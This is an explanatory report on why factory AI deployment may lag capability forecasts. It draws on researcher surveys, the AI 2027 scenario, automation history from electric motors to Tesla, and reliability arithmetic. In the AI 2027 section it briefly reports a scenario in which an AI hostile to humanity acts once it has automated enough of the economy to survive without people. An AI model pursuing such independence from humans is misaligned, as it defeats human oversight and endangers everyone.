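# What operations and manufacturing practitioners know about AI deployment bottlenecks, and whether it improves forecasts

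## What is AI deployment, and what do researchers' timelines assume about it?

AI deployment is the routine use of an artificial intelligence system in real operations. A system can go through benchmarks, demonstrations and limited trials without ever being deployed. This distinction matters in factories, warehouses and supply chains, where practitioners (people who run, equip or supply physical operations) often expect AI to arrive more slowly than AI researchers' forecasts suggest. They argue that researchers forecast when a machine will be able to do something and leave out the years between that date and ordinary use at scale.

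A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI will be able to do something. The deployment lag is the number of years from then until AI is routinely used for it at scale. The complaint combines the claim that this lag is long with the claim that researchers overlook it, and either could be true without the other.

### From a laboratory result to many plants

A camera system that checks cast metal brackets for cracks starts as a laboratory result. A research team trains an image model on photographs of sound and cracked brackets. To succeed, the model only has to tell the two apart in photographs it has not seen, and somebody has already chosen the lighting, centred the brackets and thrown out the blurred shots. Suppose the model catches 99% of cracked brackets and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. In a plant that casts 10,000 brackets a day, 100 of them cracked, it would reject 99 cracked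 brackets and 99 sound ones. Whether the plant can accept that depends on what a bracket costs and who has time to recheck the rejects, which the laboratory test does not measure.

The next stage is a pilot, a limited trial on one line or site before any decision to roll the system out. Technicians mount the camera over a conveyor and run it alongside the human inspectors, who still make the final decisions. The model has to work despite oil mist, vibration and a batch of metal with a duller finish, and the plant has to supply examples of a crack that appears only twice a year. A pilot can also go well for reasons that won't last, such as having the supplier's best engineers beside the machine and the plant's most cooperative shift running it.

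Commissioning is the work of permanently installing the equipment, testing it under production conditions and handing it over to the plant. The camera's verdict must now reach the line's controller before the bracket passes the ejector, the quality database must accept the record, and the plant's own engineers must sign off an acceptance test. Most of this is integration, the job of connecting a new system to the machines, software, data and people already in place. Many plants hire a systems integrator for it, a firm that designs, installs and commissions automation. If a robot arm picks up the bracket, the gripper must also hold the part without marking it, the arm must keep pace with the machine upstream, and someone must assess the risk of the arm injuring a worker.

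Deployment on one line begins when the plant relies on the system during an ordinary night shift, with nobody from the supplier present. The camera then needs high availability, meaning it can run for nearly all of the scheduled time, because when it goes down, either the line stops or the inspectors come back. The manager also has to remove the old inspection step. Keeping it is the cautious choice, but the plant then pays for both kinds of inspection.

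Extending a system from one line to a whole plant takes much more work because lines differ. In a brownfield plant, an existing factory with old equipment, the next line may have a controller twenty years older than the one the integrator has just connected, so part of the work must be redone. Expanding to more plants means repeating some of it at every site, with a different workforce, different customers who must accept a machine's inspection, and a different budget holder to persuade. All those sites draw on the same pool of commissioning engineers. So a prediction that AI "will do inspection by 2030" could refer to any stage, from the test photographs to the last plant.

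### Who makes the forecasts, and what they stand to gain

AI researchers are the first to learn what models can do, but few of them have commissioned a production line. Surveys of researchers may also overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field because of selection effects, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. For example, an early and much-cited survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had 170 respondents. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of them came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, a specialised area of AI, and only 29 came from the hundred most-cited authors in AI.

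Staff at AI companies have money at stake as well. *The Economist*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suggested that some of the grandest claims come "with at least one eye on marketing". That doesn't prove their forecasts wrong, though. In October 2026, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that nearly all had underestimated it. Company leaders were the main exception, and they overestimated it only slightly. The comparison covers what AI can do, so it supports the company leaders' forecasts of capability but doesn't show how far deployment will lag behind.

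Practitioners fall into three groups with different incentives. Plant users, the managers who run the lines, are held responsible for stoppages, injuries and late deliveries and get little credit for adopting early, so one would expect their forecasts to err on the slow side. Equipment sellers earn money when machines ship, and forecasts of rapid adoption help them sell. In the early 1980s, the robot industry forecast two to four times as many US robots for 1990 as the country had in 1991. Systems integrators probably see more installations go wrong than anyone else, but they also make their living from the difficulty, and saying that a plant can set up AI by itself would make their fees harder to justify.

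Economists mostly work from past technologies and national statistics, which record adoption reliably but late. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, have the clearest incentive to be accurate, because their reputation depends on their scores. But they tend to start from how often similar things have happened before, which may explain why, in Todd's comparison, they underestimated recent AI progress more than the AI experts did.

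### What AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers

The charge that researchers overlook the lag is easiest to check in a survey where thousands of them answered the same question. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. The team wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. It paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to take part. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) replied.

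That is a good sample of people who publish machine-learning papers, but not of people who install robots. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents might lack "expertise in non-technical factors that influence the trajectory of AI".

For individual tasks, such as folding laundry, the survey defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do the task within a year if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether it would choose to. For AI as a whole, the survey had two versions of the question. In one, 1,714 respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the other, 774 respondents gave dates for "full automation of labor", when, for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people.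 Both versions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. In the 2023 results, the averaged curve for machines outperforming humans at every task reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The curve for full automation of occupations reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116.

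The gap has appeared in every wave. The table gives the year by which the average forecast reached 50%. These years come from the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025), and the size of the 2016 sample comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first wave.

| Survey wave | Respondents | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable | Gap in years |
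|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

These numbers are now three years old, and AI has advanced a lot since. In October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods described the results of the 2024 wave as "coming soon", and the AI Impacts blog lists no newer posts. The 2023 wave therefore appears to be the latest with published results, and its dates for what AI can do are probably too late.

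### Expected friction or an effect of wording

Taken literally, the two questions are almost the same. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to name an occupation they could not do. The seventy-year gap between the two dates therefore needs explaining.

One explanation is that respondents assumed more friction for occupations than for tasks. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggested, based on their experience testing the questions, that respondents might have pictured physical manipulation when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or might have taken full automation to require adoption despite being instructed otherwise. The journal version omits both conjectures, and Grace and colleagues write there that they do not know what explains the gap. If the friction explanation is right, the practitioners' complaint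 fails, because researchers would already have included about seventy years of delay in their answers without being asked to.

Alternatively, the gap may be a framing effect, in which different wording changes the answers although the event is the same. The survey has plenty of evidence that its answers depend on how a question is asked. Half the respondents estimated the probability that a milestone would be reached by given years, and half gave the years by which they thought it would reach given probabilities. On the question about every task, the date with a 50% chance was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second, though the choice of format should not affect the answer.

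The order of the questions may also have led respondents to give later dates for full automation. Before giving those dates, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, and then had to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought carefully about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs together.

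The answers about the last occupation are some evidence against friction. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and the arts and media with 39. Construction, factory production and repair did not make the top five. If respondents had been thinking of physical obstacles, many would probably have named electricians or maintenance fitters. The evidence isn't conclusive, because healthcare includes plenty of manual work, and the same researchers did see a difference between physical and other work when asked about single tasks. They expected wiring a new house to be 17 years away, but all but six of the 39 tasks to be feasible within ten.

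The 2116 date also averages sharply polarised opinions. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examined the individual answers about full automation. For both 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents put the probability near zero and another put it near one, so an average date matches neither group's view. Adamczewski's own summary merges the task and occupation questions and uses the median respondent instead of the mean. It gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Using the median changes the result a lot, and Adamczewski has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

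Adamczewski also found that the task date has been reported far more widely than the occupation date. A plant manager who has read about the survey in the press has most likely seen the 2047 date but not the 2116 one. This selective reporting may partly explain the impression that researchers leave out the slow part.

Neither reading yields an estimate of the deployment lag. The friction reading would put the lag at about seventy years, a figure nobody set out to estimate, and under the framing reading the gap is noise. Settling this would take a survey that asks the same people for both a feasibility date and an adoption date, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to leave adoption aside.

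### AI 2027 and the fast build-out

AI 2027, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through the next few years. In its account of 2025, AI agents are "impressive in theory" but "in practice unreliable", and personal-assistant products struggle to find users. In its 2027, AI takes over programming, then AI research, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at thinking work.

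The physical economy changes only after that, but it changes fast. According to Knowt's study notes on the scenario, *AI 2027*, robot output reaches a million units a month by mid-2028, including specialised factory equipment, and the robot economy doubles in about a year at first and faster later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander writes that an AI hostile to humanity could act as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without people. That leaves roughly three years between the software breakthrough and an industrial base that can run without human labour.

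Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes two kinds of bottleneck that sceptics expect. Some, like the supply of computing power, slow down AI progress, while others, like regulation and the time it takes to build a factory, slow down automation. If both hold, each small improvement in AI automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, which helps produce the next improvement, and the whole process takes decades. *AI 2027* disputes the limit on AI progress, arguing that better researchers get more out of the same computers and that about half of the scaling of AI since 2020 has come from better algorithms. AI could then become superintelligent through software alone, before much new construction takes place.

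Kokotajlo also proposes a way to get the factories. Car plants already make parts much like those of robots, so a government or company could convert them, as countries converted civilian factories in wartime. Superintelligent systems in data centres would steer the robots as they weld and assemble. Until there were enough robots, the same systems could coach unskilled people through construction work over their phones. The economic and military advantage of doing this first would create enormous pressure to hurry.

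For the bracket camera, the argument is that most of the deployment lag is time spent thinking. Integrators need months to understand an old controller, and a superintelligent system would not. The argument is strongest for integration and for working out how to reorganise a line. It is weaker for steps that take time however clever the planner is, such as the delivery of a transformer or a regulator's approval.

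Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 when the scenario came out, the end of 2029 by August 2025, and December 2030 by January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The scenario stayed centred on 2027 because that was still his single most likely year and, Alexander admits, because changing it would have been annoying. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they had raised the figure to about 75%, and around the same time the group's timelines shortened slightly.

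These grades provide little evidence about factories, because Lifland and Kokotajlo discuss coding benchmarks, company revenue and valuation, computing power and how much AI speeds up software research. The robot boom comes after superintelligence in the story, so there could not yet be any evidence on it. The group also specified in 2026 that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Like the survey's instruction to think of feasibility, this assumption excludes delays caused by slow governments from the forecast dates.

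### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for a long lag also comes from computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, counts electricity and the internet as normal, so "normal" does not mean minor.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* rests on separating three stages that move at different speeds. Invention is the creation of new AI methods, innovation is turning those methods into useful applications, and diffusion is adoption across the economy. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, uses law firms as an example. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many firms adopt the tool. On the reviewer's reading of the essay, most recent advances in generative AI count as invention.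 For the bracket camera, the laboratory result is invention, the product that survives a pilot and commissioning is innovation, and diffusion is the long spread from one line to many plants.

Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons for the slow timetable. First, they argue that adoption in safety-critical and other consequential settings runs decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions, organisations and regulators limit the pace. Second, they argue that benchmarks, the usual evidence of progress, measure methods and predict economic usefulness poorly. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides describe a "big gap between models and products", so a test of a model cannot show whether the product built around it is useful.

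*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, defends the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself recursively. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously, but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kokotajlo and colleagues base their whole scenario on such a discontinuity.

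Critics have disputed the inference that slow deployment makes AI a normal technology. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that impacts may arrive gradually at first but objects that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically fair, since steep and shallow curves can look alike near the beginning and three years of sluggish pilots would be consistent with either.

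Both camps accept that factories take time to build and that new equipment is hard to fit into old plants. They disagree about how much these delays would shrink once AI can do the engineering itself. Kokotajlo's compression to a few years is at least coherent if the delays come mostly from a shortage of skilled thinking, but smarter software would shorten them only partly if they come mostly from trust, liability, negotiation and waiting for hardware. According to daily.dev's summary of a later guide by Narayanan and Kapoor to their own essay, the two see little middle ground with AI 2027 because the two views rest on different causal assumptions about technology and society.

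### Whether researchers overlook the lag

Other forecasters also account for the lag. The robotics scenario *Android Dreams* assumes that integrating robots with human workers takes at least as long as solving the AI problem. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could sustain itself without people, drawing on the clumsiness of today's humanoid robots and workers' tacit knowledge of manual tasks. Cotra thinks that point is close, while Lee thinks it may never come.

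Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the same disagreement among respondents to its survey of forecasts for 2025. Lifland expects wide effects soon, while Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, has publicly argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference between them is whether they expect large benchmark gains to bring broader impact. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Those with longer timelines scored slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The questions covered only one year of AI news, so the results do not show which group is right about factories.

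Forecasting groups have begun to ask directly how AI capabilities lead to real-world effects. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey 8 AI forecasting specialists and 10 superforecasters on how society would be affected if AI sped up AI research. The institute's monthly panel, described in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, includes industry leaders and economists as well as AI scientists.

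The most direct evidence on why insiders and outsiders disagree comes from Anthropic, an AI company with an obvious interest in the subject. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the company's staff and US adults the same questions. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that insiders and outsiders disagree about how capable AI will become but largely agree about how that will affect jobs. However, unemployment is a rough proxy for deployment, and the survey did not look at plant managers separately.

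Whether researchers miss the deployment lag depends on which researchers are meant. Narayanan and Kapoor don't, since their whole argument is about the lag. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey were told to ignore adoption, so their dates don't show whether they overlooked it. Kokotajlo and colleagues include the lag but compress it to about three years. To show that this is too short, practitioners would need to show that the delays they describe are long and that more capable software would not have shortened them.

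## How long did earlier factory automation take, and what held it up?

Historians can date when an older factory technology first worked and when ordinary plants came to rely on it. They can also ask what happened in between and how much shorter the gap would have been with more engineering skill.

### Electric motors, 1883 to 1929

In a steam-powered factory of the 1880s, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which work passed through them. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how electricity replaced this system, using engineers' papers and trade journals of the time.

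American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. For about a decade, most adopters replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors sat in the basement near the old engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor worked as before. The saving inside the building was small because fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a finished product.

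From the 1890s, some firms split the shafting into short sections, each with its own motor and group of related machines. This "group drive" typically cut coal use by 20 to 25% and let managers shut down one department without stopping the others. "Unit drive" gave every machine its own motor. It usually cost more to install, because each motor needed enough power for its machine's heaviest load, whereas a shared motor needed only enough for the group's average. But it removed the shafts, so managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, overhead cranes could reach any part of the building, and machine speeds no longer varied as belts slipped.

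In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These claims came from enthusiasts, some of whom sold electrical equipment, so they probably overstate the benefits. But they show that engineers knew by then that the gain came from better production and that the saving on power was minor.

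Unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War, almost twenty years later. Electric motors of all kinds supplied less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Devine's evidence points to several causes of the delay. Few owners would write off equipment that still worked, so unit drive went mainly into new buildings. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and a 1928 textbook described building the motor into the machine as only a "trend". Cheap electricity from utilities became widely available only in the 1910s, and before that most factories with motors generated their own.

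Some firms also needed help to benefit from electric motors. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. Systems integrators now do much the same work for a fee.

The economic historian Paul David connected this slow change to a jump in national productivity. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), he and Gavin Wright report that total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined) in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. David argued that replacing serviceable plants had not been profitable, and that the investment boom of the 1920s let firms build single-storey factories around unit drive. Economists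 now call a similar pattern, in which measured performance dips after adoption and then improves, the productivity J-curve.

David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the productivity surge. Utilities' prices fell substantially after 1914. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to use labour better. Ford's assembly methods spread in the same years. About forty years passed between the first motors and the surge, but nobody can say how many of those years were due to the old layouts.

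This history fits poorly with the idea that delays come mostly from a shortage of skilled thinking. A superintelligent adviser in 1901 could have recommended the right layout, but engineers already knew it. The adviser could have redesigned lathes faster, which would have helped, and perhaps planned the power network better. It would have had a harder time persuading an owner to scrap a steam plant that had ten good years left.

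### Flexible manufacturing in the 1980s

A flexible manufacturing system is a group of computer-controlled machine tools joined by automatic transport, so that different parts can take different routes through it. These systems were attractive because ordinary workshops wasted so much machine time. According to *Future Trends in Factory Automation* (Ayres, 1989), machines in a typical small-batch shop cut metal only 6% of the time, compared with 22% in a mass-production plant.

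Engineers first tried to build a flexible manufacturing system around 1967. The United States had four at the start of 1975 and 46 ten years later, when Japan had about 100. A survey of 253 plants that used these systems, *An International Comparison of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Technology*, found exponential growth everywhere except Eastern Europe and concluded that the "factory of the future" would soon be widespread.

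In his 1986 article *Postindustrial Manufacturing*, Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School examined how plants used 35 American and 60 Japanese systems, something installation counts don't show. The table shows his averages, except for the row on untended running, which gives the number of systems.

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Machines per system | 7 | 6 |
| Different parts made per system | 10 | 93 |
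| New parts introduced per year | 1 | 22 |
| Utilisation over two shifts | 52% | 84% |
| Systems that ran untended for part of the time | 0 | 18 |
| Years to develop and install | 2.5 to 3 | 1.25 to 1.75 |
| Working hours to develop and install | 25,000 | 6,000 |

The American plants used flexible machines to make long runs of a few parts, which cheaper, rigid machines could have done. Jaikumar compared existing plants, so some of the gap may reflect differences in what they made. But the systems were about the same size, and a ninefold difference in the variety of parts is hard to explain by product mix alone.

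Adler (1991), in *Capitalizing on New Manufacturing Technologies*, cites Jaikumar's results and blames a "static" style of management, in which companies discouraged or even prohibited changes to installed equipment. Workers also had little part in improving it. Japanese firms received 2,472 suggestions for every 100 eligible employees, compared with 13 at American firms.

Adler's own study of design software found a similar delay in a technology that needed no new machinery. By the 1980s, printed circuit board makers had for at least a decade been able to send design data straight to factory machines, yet a third of the electronics businesses he contacted had no such link. None of the board makers or aircraft companies in the study had a two-way link that let manufacturing staff enter suggested revisions into the design data. Chipmakers moved much faster because the most complex chips could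 not be made any other way. Adler concluded that firms adopt a technology quickly when they need it to stay in business, and far more slowly when it would only raise profits. That distinction probably matters for AI too. A plant that can't hire inspectors has a reason to fix problems with an inspection camera, while a plant with a full inspection team can let the pilot lapse.

### General Motors and the Fremont plant

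*Programmable Automation Industries*, a chapter of a 1984 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, mentions anecdotal evidence that some senior managers demanded automation before anyone had identified a use for it. It attributes the market's earlier slow growth to a mismatch between what sellers offered and what users were willing and able to buy.

General Motors, the largest American buyer, spent tens of billions of dollars on plants and equipment in the 1980s and planned to install thousands of robots. Its showcase was the Detroit-Hamtramck assembly plant, which opened in 1985. Press accounts described robots there spraying paint on one another, and the line ran well below its planned speed while technicians looked for faults.

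GM accounted for 40% of the US robot market, according to Tech Monitor, so its second thoughts affected the whole industry. Sales fell from 6,748 robots in 1985 to 5,713 in 1986, and the trade association feared a further 30% drop the next year. Several of the best-known manufacturers skipped the industry's annual exhibition in Chicago.

GM had a different experience in Fremont, California, where it had closed its assembly plant in 1982. The building reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture that Toyota managed, with much of the old workforce and fairly modest automation. In 1986 John Krafcik, a researcher at MIT, compared NUMMI with the old Fremont plant, GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. He corrected for differences between the plants, such as car size, since a bigger car takes longer to build (MacDuffie and Pil,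 2012).

*The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reports the results. After the corrections, Framingham needed 31 hours of work per car, NUMMI 19 and Takaoka 16. Framingham's cars had about 130 assembly defects per hundred, and NUMMI's and Takaoka's had about 45. NUMMI had kept the old plant's building and many of its workers, and it came close to Toyota's standard without a new generation of robots.

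Four plants are too few to rule out luck, but Krafcik and Roos (1988), in *High Performance Manufacturing*, drew on visits to 54 assembly plants in 15 countries and found that production management policy was the best predictor of performance. Krafcik's article introducing the term "lean production", as summarised in Lean Blog's *Who Coined Lean Production?* (2013), found that an index of management practices predicted a plant's productivity far better than its level of automation or its country did.

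These are correlations, and the researchers built the management index themselves. A well-managed plant may also get more out of the robots it buys, so the finding doesn't mean that robots were useless. But a forecaster who knew only how much automation each plant had would have predicted its output poorly.

### Tesla in 2018 and Boeing in 2019

Tesla bought the Fremont building in 2010 and later made one of the most ambitious attempts to automate car assembly there. It aimed to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017 and missed the target badly. Tesla tore out an elaborate network of conveyors meant to carry parts to the line because it did not work. In April 2018 Elon Musk, the chief executive, wrote that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". The company added an assembly line with more manual work under a large tent and built more than 5,000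 cars in the last week of June.

Boeing took longer to change course. Starting in 2015, it introduced robots that worked in pairs, one inside and one outside the body of its 777 airliner, to drill holes and insert fasteners. The two had to stay precisely aligned through the metal skin of a large, curved structure. In November 2019, Dominic Gates reported in *The Seattle Times* that Boeing had abandoned the robots after years of trouble. Mechanics went back to inserting the fasteners by hand, but a simpler automated tool that Boeing had already refined on another aircraft drilled the holes.

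Tesla kept its robots for welding car bodies, and Boeing kept a machine for drilling. Both dropped automation for jobs where the parts are awkward to handle or hard to line up. The reversal delayed Tesla by about six months, which is short compared with the time electrification took but was expensive for a company short of money.

### Why spot welding worked

Robots did succeed at spot welding, the joining of sheet-metal panels at many small points, and car plants adopted them widely. Welding robots were available in the 1960s, and GM installed a line of them in its Lordstown, Ohio, plant around 1970. The robots did not need to see, because clamps held the panels in the same place every time and a weld slightly off its mark would usually still hold. Plants also had a reason to automate the job, since welding guns were heavy and the work was hot and unpleasant.

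Robots also made economic sense for car makers. Ayres reports that the engineering for a new robot application could cost up to twice as much as the robot, which put off small firms and first-time buyers. A car maker could spread that cost over hundreds of thousands of identical bodies and reprogram the robots when the model changed, while a workshop that made fifty different brackets would have had to pay for engineering repeatedly.

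Ayres dates the first practical assembly robots to after 1980, about twenty years after the first industrial robots went on sale, and they were still not widely accepted when he wrote. Tani (1987), in *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration*, found that Japan stood out for assembly robots in its electronics industry, while other countries used robots mostly for welding in car plants. The lag therefore depends on the task as much as on the technology, so a single date for the arrival of robots in factories would have been wrong for most jobs.

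### How fast robots spread

Tani, working at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, counted robots per thousand manufacturing workers from 1974 to 1985, mainly to measure how far other countries trailed Japan. He removed simple manipulators from the Japanese statistics because other countries did not count them as robots. By 1985 Japan had 7.5 robots per thousand workers and the United States had 1.0.

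On a logarithmic scale, the curves for six large economies rose at similar slopes, so Tani fitted them all with one slope and let each country start at a different height. The shared slope was 0.1675 a year in base-10 logarithms, which means that robot density grew by 47% a year. Dividing a country's gap in height by the slope gives its lag in years. The American gap was 0.7285, and 0.7285 / 0.1675 is about 4.3 years. West Germany came out 4.9 years behind Japan, Italy 5.8, France 6.3 and Britain 7.5. (The paper's summary puts the range at 4.4 to 7.8 years, slightly different from its own regression table.)

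All these countries could buy much the same robots, so the lags reflect differences in adoption. Wages explain part of the lags. Across seven countries in 1984, hourly wages accounted for about 81% of the variation in robot density, but the figure falls to 19% when the United States is included, which had the highest wages but only middling use of robots. Tani suspected that an overvalued dollar had inflated the American wage figure. Jaikumar's and Krafcik's findings suggest that management also played a part, but eight countries are too few to settle the matter.

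Lags between countries are shorter than the full lag from first use. The table gives rough US dates, taken from Devine for motors and from Ayres and Tani for the rest.

| Technology | First used or sold | How far it had spread | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 1883 | 53% of capacity for driving machinery, 1919 | 36 |
| Numerically controlled machine tools | 1955 | About 5% of machine tools, 1983 | 28 |
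| Industrial robots | 1959 | One per 1,000 manufacturing workers, 1985 | 26 |
| Flexible manufacturing systems | About 1967 | 46 systems, start of 1985 | 18 |

The row for machine tools shows why stocks change so slowly. By 1983 numerically controlled machines, which follow coded instructions, made up a third of new purchases, but factories still had their old machines. The 5% share understates the importance of the numerically controlled machines, because many of the older ones did little production work.

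Tani thought Japan's curve could help predict what other countries would do. If the pattern had held, the United States would have matched Japan's 1985 density in about 1989. But the growth depended heavily on a few car makers, and sales were already falling in 1986. The International Federation of Robotics put American density at 295 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2023. That implies average growth of about 9% a year since 1985, far below the 47% of Tani's period, although the two counts may not match exactly.

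Adoption can also be fast. By the federation's count, China doubled its robot density in four years and reached 470 per 10,000 employees in 2023, well ahead of the United States. In 2024, China received 54% of the roughly 542,000 robots installed in factories worldwide. China has built many factories in recent decades, and Ayres noted in the 1980s that finding useful work for robots was much harder in older plants than in new ones. Part of China's advantage may therefore be the same one American firms had when they built new plants in the 1920s.

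### How far these cases apply to AI

Hamtramck, Tesla and Boeing are famous because their automation failed publicly, while a welding line that opens on time rarely makes the news. These cases are therefore useful mainly for showing how automation fails, not how often. Devine's figures on motors, Tani's robot counts and Krafcik's plants are better evidence of speed because they were not chosen for ending badly. They still show long delays, but the delays vary a lot between countries and firms.

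AI also differs from these technologies in ways that should speed its adoption. Software can be copied at almost no cost, and a camera that checks brackets does not need a new building or a power station. Much of the expense of older robots came from engineering each job so that a machine that could not see could do it, and a robot that can see and adjust needs less of that engineering. But people have long expected better sensing to speed up automation. In 1988 Ayres thought it "quite safe" to project that machines guided by vision or touch would be practical by 1990 and fairly widespread by 2000. In the same article he remarked that market forecasts for automation had been consistently too optimistic.

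If a plant puts AI into one part of a process and leaves the rest alone, the results may be as disappointing as they were when early electric motors turned the old shafts. Software makes the first step cheaper, but the plant still has to rearrange the work around it.

Jaikumar's figures give a rough idea of how much time better engineering could save. Japanese teams got a system running in about a quarter of the working hours that American teams needed, and in a little over half the calendar time. The gap in calendar time was presumably smaller because extra skill does less to shorten steps such as building the machines, shipping them and testing them on real parts. If AI engineers cut the hours even further, calendar time would probably also fall, but by a smaller proportion.

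## Why can an AI system that passes its tests still fail to speed up a factory?

Laboratory tests of robots and cameras usually produce a single figure, the share of attempts that succeeded. Plant engineers use that figure to calculate how failures would affect a whole shift, or a line of machines that depend on one another. These short calculations explain much of why a 99% success rate may not impress them.

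### Many steps and many cycles

Suppose a robot assembles a pump in 20 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 98%. To finish 99% of its pumps without a mistake, the robot would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that any failure spoils the pump. The second assumption is often too pessimistic. If the robot detects a dropped screw and can retry once with the same odds of success, a step fails only once in 10,000 attempts, and the whole job succeeds 99.8% of the time. So detecting mistakes can help more than making fewer of them. Detection doesn't help with mistakes that can't be undone, such as a stripped thread, and each retry adds seconds that the line's schedule may not allow.

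Suppose a robot does one step every minute and fails 1% of the time. An eight-hour shift has 480 cycles, so the robot fails about five times. If someone needs five minutes to walk over, clear the jam and restart it, the plant loses about 24 minutes, or 5% of the shift. If the only technician who understands the robot takes an hour to arrive, it runs for about five of the eight hours. The robot's test score is the same in both cases. Somebody also has to stay within reach of the robot, so the plant may not save as much labor as it expected.

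### Availability and linked machines

Availability, the share of scheduled time in which a machine can run, depends on how often the machine fails and how long each repair takes:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

The robot above runs for 100 minutes between failures and takes five minutes to restart, so its availability is 100 / 105, or about 95%. A machine that runs for 99 hours and then takes an hour to fix has an availability of 99%, and so does one that runs for 495 minutes and then stops for five.

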